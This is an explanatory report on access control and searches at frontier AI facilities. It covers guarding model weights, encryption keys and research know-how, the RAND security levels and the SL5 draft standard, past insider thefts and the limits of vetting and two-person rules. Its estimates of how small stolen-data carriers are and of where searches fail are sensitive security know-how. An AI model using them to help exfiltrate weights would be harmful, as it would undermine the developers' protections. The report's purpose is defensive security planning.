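# Access control and searches at frontier AI facilities: what screening finds and what it misses

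## What a frontier AI facility protects and where searches fit

A frontier AI facility is a building or group of buildings where a company trains, stores or runs AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Most of the floor space is a data centre, with halls of computers and the equipment to power and cool them. The researchers' offices may be on the same site or in another city. Access control determines who may go through the facility's doors, and searches check what people carry in or out. Airports, prisons and intelligence agencies have used both for decades. Guidance written for AI companies is much newer, and the scale of protection it uses dates from 2024.

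### What the building holds

The central asset is the model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and limits. A thief also avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) argued for guarding the weights and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

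Weights fill terabytes of storage. When the model runs, servers load them into accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A well-run facility encrypts the stored copy, so the encryption keys are a separate asset, and a very small one. The accelerators matter both for their price and for the data they hold. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strongest level of protection, notes that data exist unencrypted in the chip's memory during computation, and that makers of current commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

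A facility also has to protect the rooms where people discuss research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, which are found in code, documents and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a glimpse of a screen. A search can keep a recorder out of a meeting, but it can't stop participants from remembering what was said.

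A company may hold the same weights in several places because it trains, studies and serves the model on different systems. RAND warns that a less secure extra copy undoes good protection elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. A search at the data centre door protects only the copies inside the data centre.

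### Who can reach it

People reach these assets with a login or a door pass, and the people with the most login access are often not those with the most physical access. Researchers typically work with weights from a desk and may never enter the server hall. Technicians handle drives and accelerators but need no login to the model. Guards can open most doors and walk the halls at night. Cleaners enter offices and meeting rooms after hours, when the day's work is still on the whiteboards. Contractors come to work on the cooling, power and cabling. Most visitors see little beyond a meeting room.

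Any of them except an unaccompanied stranger can become an insider, a person who misuses authorised access, whether by choice, under pressure or for someone else. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report, and those who commented generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They disagreed sharply over how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought a cut of that size unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The dispute is mostly about logins, but each extra person with a pass to the server hall also adds entries and exits that somebody has to check.

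### Three jobs of a search

Keeping devices out protects rooms and networks. The targets are portable electronic devices, meaning any carried item that can record, store or transmit data (including phones, watches and some medical devices), and implants, which an intruder attaches to equipment or leaves in a room. Appearance is a poor guide to what an object does. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can give someone full remote control of a device. Searches have to find these items on the way in, because a recorder with a radio can transmit its recordings from inside the room unless the walls block the signal.

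Keeping data in requires finding storage media on people who leave. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on the bandwidth of the lines out of the area that holds the weights, so that a thief inside the network cannot send such large files away quickly. At one megabyte per second (an illustrative figure), sending a single terabyte takes more than eleven days. But an ordinary portable drive holds that much, and a person can carry it out in a minute. A tighter network limit therefore gives a thief more reason to carry the data out and makes the facility more dependent on its exit search. The same draft also calls for sending large legitimate transfers out on encrypted physical media, so guards cannot treat every drive as contraband and need a record of which drives may leave, and with whom.

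Guards also search for company hardware, including drives, accelerators and whole servers, to keep it from being taken out of the facility. The person carrying it is often someone whose job is to move it. Guards rely heavily on an inventory because they cannot tell from a drive found in a toolbox whether it belongs there. A thief can do little with an encrypted drive without the key, but may be able to read everything stored on an unencrypted one.

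A facility can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Airports concentrate on what people bring in, and shops on what people take out. An AI facility has to check both, and the objects it checks for are ones its staff need for their work.

### From the street to the rack

Suppose a manufacturer's technician comes to replace a failed drive in a facility that follows the 2026 draft. A fence marks the edge of the site, and a guard at the gate checks the technician's name against the day's list. At the building door, reception verifies the technician's identity and logs the visit. A controlled area inside the building surrounds the Red Zone, the draft's name for an area where people and machines may process or store protected AI information.

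The search happens at this point. The technician leaves their phone and watch in a locker because the draft permits no wireless devices in a Red Zone. Guards then carry out screening, checking the technician and the toolbox with an instrument or by eye to decide whether either needs a closer look. An alarm or random selection leads to a longer secondary search, which determines whether the technician or toolbox is carrying a prohibited item.

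The technician next enters an access control vestibule, or mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. The technician authenticates by more than one method while sensors check that nobody has followed them in. Inside, an escort with the facility's highest clearance stays close throughout and logs the work. The two-person integrity rule requires two authorised people to be present. The escort unlocks the rack, which is shielded to limit the signals that computers leak. The drive inside holds encrypted data, and in the draft's design the weights become readable only within the accelerator.

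The checks run in reverse order on the way out. If the failed drive is allowed to leave at all, the guard matches its serial number to a written release and screens the technician again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place both device-free research areas and exit screening at the fourth of their five levels, which means many facilities with weaker protection may have neither.

The layers do not substitute for one another. A fence delays an intruder but does not stop an employee, and encryption makes a stolen drive useless but does not affect a hidden microphone. Searches come in the middle of the sequence and address authorised people carrying prohibited objects in or out, which doors and encryption do not prevent.

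### Counting hits and false alarms

No search finds everything, and two figures describe how well a search works. Detection probability is the share of prohibited items that the search finds. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless people or objects that it flags. In the invented example below, 100 people pass a checkpoint and five of them carry one prohibited item each.

| | Carries a prohibited item | Carries none | Total |
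|---|---|---|---|
| Guards flag the person | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Guards let the person pass | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The detection probability is 4 out of 5, or 80%, and the false alarm rate is 19 out of 95, or 20%. A guard would naturally want to know a different figure, the probability that a flagged person is carrying something. That is 4 out of 23, about 17%, and it depends heavily on how rare carriers are. If only one entry in 10,000 involved a prohibited item and the two rates stayed the same, the checkpoint would produce about 2,000 false alarms per 10,000 entries, with an 80% chance of finding the one real item. Guards who work through thousands of false alarms have good reason to start letting flagged people through without checking them.

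Raising a detector's sensitivity usually raises both its detection probability and its false alarm rate, so a high detection probability means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting. It also means little unless the object is specified, because the same check may find nearly every phone and miss most items of another kind.

Adding layers of screening catches more only if the layers fail for different reasons. Two checks that each find 80% of items, and whose misses are independent, together miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If both checks detect only metal, the second adds nothing when the object contains none. RAND's security benchmarks apply the same idea, calling for two independent security layers at the third level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. These layers cover the whole system, and few of them would be searches.

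### The five security levels

How much a facility should spend on security depends on which attackers it expects. RAND's scale, from SL1 to SL5, ties each security level to a class of attacker and describes that class by roughly how many people, how much time and how much money it devotes to one operation.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
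| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure decades in the making |

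By definition, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, or most of their operations. SL5 is defined less confidently, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level.

RAND doesn't include insiders in its threat model until SL3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company that aims for SL2 therefore has guards and visitor logs but no particular reason to search its own staff. At SL3 the benchmark adds routine sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices. SL4 bans devices near the weights, and SL5 adds supervised access for everyone and rigorous device inspections.

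All of this is expert judgement rather than measurement. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the top two levels, with some thinking the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker and others thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed far more about the feasibility of physical intrusion and human spying than about ordinary hacking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar split two years later. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the more advanced physical measures were worth their cost, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential. People who have spent careers on physical espionage may know of cases that the others do not, or they may overrate the threat they know best, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which.

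RAND described its benchmarks as a starting point, not a complete standard. Others have since built fuller sets of controls on them, including the 2026 draft for SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have extended the scale from model weights to research know-how.

### Where the laboratories stand

As far as the published estimates show, no outside body has publicly certified any frontier company's position on the scale, so outsiders guess at it. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few of the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. She presented this as her own estimate and said that nobody had stated it publicly. Her remark about laptops fits the lower end of the range, since under RAND's SL2 benchmark weights are kept only on servers. *AI companies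 have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated forum post, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 credible, though the company had not justified it.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, gives a slightly higher estimate, placing the frontier companies at broadly the equivalent of SL3. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, an allowlist of programs that can run, and with partial progress on another, a cap on outgoing data, which Anthropic enforces in its network although SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware. The essay also says that an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic comfortably meeting SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*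 that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5.

The change from 2025 to 2026 may be real, or the two commentators may have used different standards. Both judged security as a whole, and neither cites any test of doors or searches at a laboratory.

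## Deciding what a search must find

Before a facility buys detectors or trains guards, it has to list what a search must find. For each asset, the list should give the smallest carrier, meaning the smallest object on which a person could take the asset out of the building or, for a conversation, record it inside. An asset's value is a poor guide to the size of its carrier. A server full of accelerators is too heavy for most people to carry and hard for a guard to miss, while the key that decrypts a drive full of weights fits on a slip of paper.

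### From parameters to memory cards

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual trained numbers) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral (October 2026), has 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights come to 1.05 terabytes (TB). At two bytes, a common choice during training, they would come to 2.1 TB. Developers can also compress a finished model to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, which would reduce these weights to about 0.53 TB. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, so their security teams have to do this calculation with their own figures.

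A microSD card, the memory card used in cameras and some phones, is smaller than a thumbnail, and shops sell cards that hold a terabyte. Mistral's model at one byte per parameter is slightly too big for one such card, so a thief would need a second card or one with more capacity. The compressed version would fill about half of a one-terabyte card.

Copying the weights takes much longer than carrying the copy out. At 200 megabytes per second, an assumed speed for fast removable storage, copying 1.05 TB takes about 88 minutes. The thief also needs a machine that holds the weights in readable form and accepts the card. Somebody alone on a night shift could spend an hour and a half at a rack more easily than somebody working beside a colleague whose job is to watch.

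The size of the weights therefore helps defenders only while the thief is copying them, when limits on output can stretch those 88 minutes into days. At the exit, the guard is looking for something the size of a thumbnail, and a model ten times larger would need only a few more cards or an ordinary portable drive.

### Keys, conversations and hardware

A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long, about 33 billion times smaller than the Mistral weights. In hexadecimal it is 64 characters, which a person can copy onto paper in a minute or memorize in an evening, and no search will reliably stop someone from leaving with it. But a key is useless without the encrypted data, so an exit search that finds the drive holding that data is still useful after a key has leaked. The facility protects the key itself by never showing it to anyone, for example by keeping it inside hardware that decrypts data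 without revealing the key.

Speech takes more storage than a key, but still very little. At 32 kilobits per second, enough for clear speech, an hour takes 32,000 × 3,600 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 14 megabytes (MB). A one-terabyte card would hold nearly 70,000 hours, or about eight years of continuous sound. Storage puts no practical limit on a recorder, so its size depends on the microphone, the power supply and any radio.

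A recorder that transmits can stay in the room, but if it has no radio, someone has to carry out the recorder or at least its memory card. The exit search then has to detect the same tiny object as in the theft of weights.

How bulky a document is depends on its medium. At about 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text take up 6 MB. Printed on one side, the same pages fill four reams of paper and weigh around 10 kilograms. Someone could also photograph pages or screens with a phone. Each photo takes up a few megabytes and every page has to be photographed separately, but people routinely carry phones.

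Hardware is the easiest thing for a search to find. An accelerator module is larger than a hand and full of metal, and a complete server needs a trolley. Guards can find a module in any bag they open, but they need the inventory to tell whether it may leave. The memory beside the chip loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a thief who steals an accelerator gets a valuable component but no model weights.

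| Asset | Approximate size | Smallest carrier | What a search can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1.05 trillion parameters at one byte | 1.05 TB | One or two memory cards | Find laptops, drives and phones; find cards much less dependably |
| 256-bit key | 32 bytes | Paper or memory | Almost nothing |
| One hour of speech | 14 MB | A small recorder | Find the recorder on the way in, if guards look for electronics |
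| 2,000 pages of text | 6 MB | A memory card | Find paper and phones; find cards much less dependably |
| A research idea | A few sentences | Memory | Nothing |
| Accelerator | Larger than a hand | The module itself | Find it, if guards open every bag and check every trolley |

A search can plausibly stop hardware, drives, laptops and phones, and it has a fair chance of finding recorders built from ordinary parts. Memory cards are harder to find, and a planner should not count on finding them without a measured detection probability for an object of that size. If that probability is low, the facility can search everyone far more closely, which takes more time and intrudes more on privacy. Or it can make cards hard to fill by having no usable ports near the weights and leaving nobody alone with the weights. A guard's list should not include ideas or memorised keys, because a search cannot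 find them.

### Why know-how is harder to contain than weights

Weights are easy to put on a list of search targets because a company can gather them on a few secured servers and treat them as one object. It can't gather research know-how in one place the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how "algorithmic insights" and include methods for training a model, improving it after training and running it more cheaply. A thief who can't get a training recipe as code can go after the internal document that describes it, or find an engineer willing to talk about it.

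How easily an idea leaks depends partly on its size and on how many people need it for their work. Some ideas also leak through the product. Competitors could see from outside that a company had built a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. Searching employees doesn't protect an idea that a rival can work out by using the product.

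Large files are slow to copy, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their main example of a valuable but compact idea is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A custom training pipeline, by contrast, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Nobody is likely to memorise that much, so an exit search for storage media has some purpose. But 50,000 lines at 40 characters each take up only 2 MB, about half a million times less than the Mistral weights, so a network limit that delays the theft of a model by days would barely slow the theft of the code.

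Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen training method can be used in each new model the thief builds, provided they have the computing power, data and engineers. A thief without those resources can still sell the method to someone who has them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had obtained this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards considerably more useful.

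Past progress in language models gives a rough estimate of how much such methods are worth together. For models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that average rate, a developer whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2.8 times the computing power for the same result (2 to the power of 12/8). The average is little help in estimating the value of any single stolen idea, and an idea loses its value as a secret once rivals discover it for themselves.

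Protecting know-how requires protecting the weights first, because access to them can reveal some of the methods behind them. The additional measures mostly restrict people. The main one is compartmentalisation, in which each person sees only the part of the work they need and few people know the whole. The top two levels also restrict researchers' travel and communication, which burdens daily work much more than securing files does.

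Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts, who rated both human spying and exploiting weaknesses in the defender's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The ratings come from yes-or-no judgements rather than counts of incidents, but they suggest that a company worried mainly about its ideas should expect less from the search at its door than one worried mainly about its model weights.

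### The routes insiders have used

A planner can check the target list against past cases by asking how the information left in each one and whether a search would have stopped it. Planners cannot use these cases to estimate how often searches fail, because courts and investigators only see the thefts that somebody noticed.

**Through the network.** In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google software engineer of stealing AI trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software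 that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They contained know-how about building AI systems, not model weights. Searching him as he left work each evening would have found nothing, because he moved the files over the network.

The jury also convicted him of economic espionage, but a judge threw out that part of the verdict in August, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge concluded that the evidence could not prove the engineer knew or intended, during the months of copying, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI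 trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used the engineer's badge several times to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting his own company. If so, Google's entry records were wrong about who was in the building, and a guard comparing faces with badges would have been more likely to notice than any detector.

**By photograph.** In a separate case, a grand jury has indicted three Silicon Valley engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The charges, set out in the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, include moving confidential data to Iran. One defendant allegedly used a phone to photograph another's work screen about 24 times the night before the two travelled to Iran in December 2023, according to California Insider's *Ex-Google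 Engineers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets to Send to Iran*. At a few megabytes each, 24 photographs take up less than 100 MB.

A phone ban enforced by searches can stop people from photographing screens only if the screens stay inside the building. If an employee can open the same documents on a laptop at home, a search at the office can't stop them from photographing the documents there. What a search must find therefore depends on an earlier decision about which information people may see outside the searched area.

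The case most relevant to door searches involves a hidden audio recorder and is still before the courts. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found the recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The company concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. Agents arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to *Help wanted* in The Straits Times.

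The complaint states that the engineer had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there. The room had no camera when the recorder was put there. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that OpenAI then added one, which allegedly filmed him entering and checking the place where the recorder had been. The complaint also describes a second recorder in a bag he had left in another room. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

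Prosecutors have since described a larger collection. In a 23 November filing, they said the engineer's computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They said he appeared to have uploaded some of them to a cloud service and that his phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership.

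If these dates are right, the recorder that OpenAI found cannot have made all the recordings, because it was installed only at the end of the month. Prosecutors had earlier said that the engineer's phone contained pictures of at least one other hidden recorder, CBS News reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

The engineer denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that the judge who granted bail on 24 November said there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. Prosecutors had told the court a week earlier that they knew of no evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, though at the hearing they said his computer held trade-secret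 material. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Whatever the verdict, someone got a recorder into the room. A search at the building entrance could have found it only if guards had been looking for electronics and had known which items to refuse. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, while Tom's Guide, in *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, identified it as a small, relatively inexpensive development board with a microphone. Engineers own such boards for ordinary reasons, and a guard who sees laptops and loose electronics all day would have had little reason to stop one.

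A lock and a device check at the conference room itself would have been more practical. They could have kept out both an unauthorised visitor and a recorder, and they would have inconvenienced few people because only executives and their assistants were supposed to use the room.

Tom's Guide also reports that a security sweep found the recorder. If the company's estimate of the installation date is right, the sweep ended the recording after about two days. The device's contents were encrypted, so staff could not read them. A facility that finds such a recorder may therefore have to assume that it captured every conversation in the room since the last clean sweep.

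Government agencies have dealt with insiders for much longer than AI companies have, and at guarded sites with strict rules. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, passed hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. She told her court-martial in 2013 that she had copied files onto rewritable discs at work and later carried the files to the United States on a memory card. An exit search would easily have found the discs, but soldiers in her unit kept music and films on discs, so finding one would have meant little. The guard would have needed a rule that no recordable disc could leave without a written release.

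Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, took a very large number of classified documents in 2013. In 2016, a House of Representatives committee put the number at about 1.5 million, a figure his supporters dispute. He wrote in his memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), that he carried files out on memory cards, the carrier that a search is least likely to find. He has been charged but never tried, so his account has not been tested in court. He had also worked as a systems administrator, a job in which copying large amounts of data looks normal. Limits on what an administrator can copy alone would have addressed this theft more directly than a closer search at the exit.

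Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. According to the FBI's affidavit, he first typed out their contents, then worried about being caught at work and took paper documents home to photograph. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Metal detectors do not respond to plain paper, so a guard would have had to open his bag and look through the pages to find them.

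Colleagues had earlier chances to stop him. The Air Force Inspector General's report of December 2023 says that staff once saw him with a handwritten note about intelligence and told him to shred it. Nobody checked what was on the note or whether he destroyed it. The same investigation found no controls on what staff printed during the night shift. With a log of print jobs, an exit guard could have compared the contents of a bag with what had been printed.

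Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took home paper and digital files a little at a time for about two decades, until his arrest in 2016. Investigators seized material from his house and car. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information, and in 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Prosecutors did not show that he had passed any of the material on.

Even a weak exit search should eventually catch someone who keeps removing material. Suppose, using invented figures, that random searches have a 2% chance of catching each removal and that a person makes 200 of them. The chance of getting through every time is 0.98 to the power of 200, or less than 2%. Martin continued for so long that it seems searches were very rare, guards did not recognise what they saw, or the chances were not independent because guards trusted a familiar face. Someone stealing model weights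 may need only one trip, in which case the same search has only a 2% chance of stopping the theft.

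## Deciding who may enter, and with whom

A thief who needs only one trip is likely to get past occasional searches. A facility therefore depends heavily on earlier decisions about who may reach the weights and whether anyone may be alone with them. The company vets a person, authorises them for particular zones, checks their identity, admits them through a vestibule, accompanies them inside, records the visit and eventually withdraws their access.

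Nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected failures at several of these steps in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warned against assuming, for example, that background checks solve the insider problem, that insiders will not conspire, or that staff follow the security rules. Because they chose cases where protection failed, their guide can't show how often the same measures work.

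### Vetting

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for national security jobs. The company consults sources that are legally available to private firms, and at SenL-4 and SenL-5 it also interviews the person and their references. People at higher levels accept more obligations, but only those at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone alone.

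| Level | Obligations | Entry to a Red Zone |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Sign a non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge monitoring | Escorted |
| SenL-3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | Escorted |
| SenL-4 | Also give notice of travel and accept dual authorisation | Escorted |
| SenL-5 | Also follow custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving | Unescorted, but never alone |

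Vetting can turn up a false CV, a hidden conviction or debts that would make someone easy to bribe. It works poorly against a person with a clean record who acquires a motive later. Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving engineer at a Russian nuclear plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992, a little at a time over several months. Inflation had reduced the value of his salary, giving him a motive that no check at hiring could have found.

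For this reason the draft includes rescreening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Even at SenL-5, the highest level, the former Google engineer's eleven months of copying could have fallen entirely between two screenings.

Monitoring is meant to cover the gap left by screening. At the lowest levels it consists of periodic criminal checks and account audits, and at SenL-5 the company closely watches what people do on the most restricted systems. The draft reproduces commentary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which notes that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. Security teams rarely see such behaviour, so NIST recommends also involving human resources and lawyers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave similar advice in *Assembling a Multi-Disciplinary Insider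 Threat Management Team* (2026). The team still needs someone willing to act on a warning sign, even though most disgruntled employees never steal anything.

### Who goes on the list

Authorisation determines where a vetted person may go. The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Black Zones have no network path to protected information and may be in the same building as Red Zones. Zoning works best against opportunists, who would have to enter a zone where they have no reason to be. It does not affect people who work in that zone, and it depends on locks.

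Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to limit the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and arithmetic explains why. If one person in 1,000 were willing to steal the weights (an invented rate), a group of 20 would have about a 2% chance of including such a person, and a group of 500 about a 39% chance. The real difference could be larger, because a company can vet 20 people much more thoroughly than 500.

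The experts on the other side worried about harm to research. RAND's answer is to let most researchers use the weights without being able to copy them. Researchers can send inputs to a model and receive outputs, or train it further, through software that the security team has judged hard to abuse. But many current workflows do not fit this arrangement because, as RAND notes, popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give the user full access to the weights.

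For researchers who need that freedom, RAND describes a room with no outside connections, where security staff make sure no electronic storage enters or leaves. RAND includes this option at SL3, one level below its general ban on devices near the weights. A company that chose it would therefore need an effective search at the room's door earlier than the benchmarks otherwise suggest. RAND also warns that it may become harder over time to be sure people carry no digital technology.

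The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes it harder to keep the list short. It puts every access point to the protected network inside a Red Zone, including those in research offices, and lets only SenL-5 holders enter unescorted. Entering one of these offices unescorted therefore requires the same clearance as custody of the weights. A company with 300 researchers on the network would have to clear most of them to the top level or escort them every day. Escorting all 300, at one custodian for every ten people (the draft sets no ratio), would take 30 custodians at a time.

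If a data hall is always occupied, keeping two people in it takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

The experts who wanted a limit in the low tens have the better case for people who can copy the weights, but that limit is unrealistic if it covers everyone who enters a Red Zone. A company could keep two lists, a short one for a locked area around the machines that hold the weights and a longer one for the rest of the zone. Thiergart and colleagues already isolate those machines on the network, but they have not settled whether the physical separation should be by rack, room or building.

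### At the door

An identity check matches the person at the door to a name on the list. It works against outsiders with a stolen badge and employees who stand in for each other, as an intern allegedly did for the Google engineer. A fingerprint or face scan is harder to lend than a badge, but it creates legal work. Illinois, for example, requires written consent before a private company collects either. Thiergart and colleagues list that state's biometric privacy law among their unresolved problems with monitoring staff.

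Without a vestibule, one valid badge can open the door for two people. The draft therefore requires vestibules at every Red Zone entrance and exit. If there is any doubt about someone's identity, guards can hold that person between the two doors while they check. This guards against outsiders who follow an employee in and employees who politely hold the door, but not against authorised insiders, who can pass through on every visit.

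Vestibules are also slow. If each person takes 20 seconds (an assumed time), 300 researchers would need 100 minutes to pass through one. Bunn and Sagan's warning about security rules applies here, because a queue every morning gives everyone a reason to want a shortcut. A server rack does not fit through a vestibule built for people, so deliveries need a larger entrance with an equally strict procedure.

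Guards are insiders too, and a guard may be able to override a door, add a visitor to the day's list and decide whom to search. At SL3, RAND recommends that the company or a high-end security firm run physical security instead of the building's owner. That should produce better guards, but one may still be dishonest. A company can reduce the risk by dividing the work so that the guard who operates the door cannot change the access list or edit the log.

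The SL5 draft requires an escort in a Red Zone for anyone without SenL-5 clearance, including guards. This makes the draft's alarm rules harder to meet, because they give guards five minutes to respond if sensitive material is accessible in the room, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers. A company would have to clear its response force to SenL-5 or keep a SenL-5 holder within five minutes of every Red Zone at all hours.

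### Escorts and pairs

Escorts accompany people whom the company has not cleared for the zone. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, describes it as standard practice to require the right clearance for sensitive areas and to record escorted visits. An escort can keep a visitor away from the wrong racks, but recognising tampering during a repair takes technical knowledge. A facility that assigns whoever is free will often send someone without that knowledge.

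Two-person integrity guards against people who already have clearance. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army microbiologist, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Door records showed that he had spent unusually long evenings alone in his laboratory shortly before the mailings. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a colleague in the room would have made it much harder for Ivins to prepare the anthrax.

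The two-person rule depends on the second person paying attention and being willing to object. A junior technician may hesitate to challenge a senior one, and two people who have worked together for years may stop watching each other. The rule works best against someone acting alone on impulse, because that person has to find an accomplice or give up.

A two-person rule fails when the two people collude. One conspirator usually recruits the other, so the risk is higher than it would be for two people chosen at random. If one person in 1,000 were willing to steal (an invented rate), both members of a random pair would be willing only one time in a million. Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984, a case that Bunn and Sagan discuss at length.

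NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the people who share such duties. Suppose two of 20 custodians are conspirators and the company assigns partners at random. On any shift, the first has a one in 19 chance of working with the second. Over 20 shifts, the chance that they work together at least once is about 66%. Rotation delays the pair and prevents them from choosing when they work together, but it will probably not stop them if they are patient, so someone outside the pair has to search both of them when they leave.

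An attacker can also force two honest people to cooperate. In December 2004 a gang took the families of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast hostage and made the officials help remove £26.5 million from the bank. Neither vetting nor a rule requiring both men to be present would have helped. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes proactive protection for executives and for people who handle sensitive material, which would make such coercion harder.

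The draft pairs the physical rule with dual authorisation, in which two people must approve a sensitive command on a computer. For operations on the weights, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. A company can enforce dual authorisation by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person holds all of it. Similarly, RAND's SL3 requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve any copy of the full weights. A computer applies the rule every time, while two people in a server hall can separate for ten minutes without anyone noticing. But dual authorisation adds little protection if an approver confirms every request without reading it.

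### Visiting evaluators

Outside evaluators who test a model's capabilities or a company's security may need more access than any other visitor. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires an elite external team, with access to design documents and code, to test the company's defences. But most people who evaluate a model only need to query it and read the answers, so they can work through a restricted interface without access to the weights.

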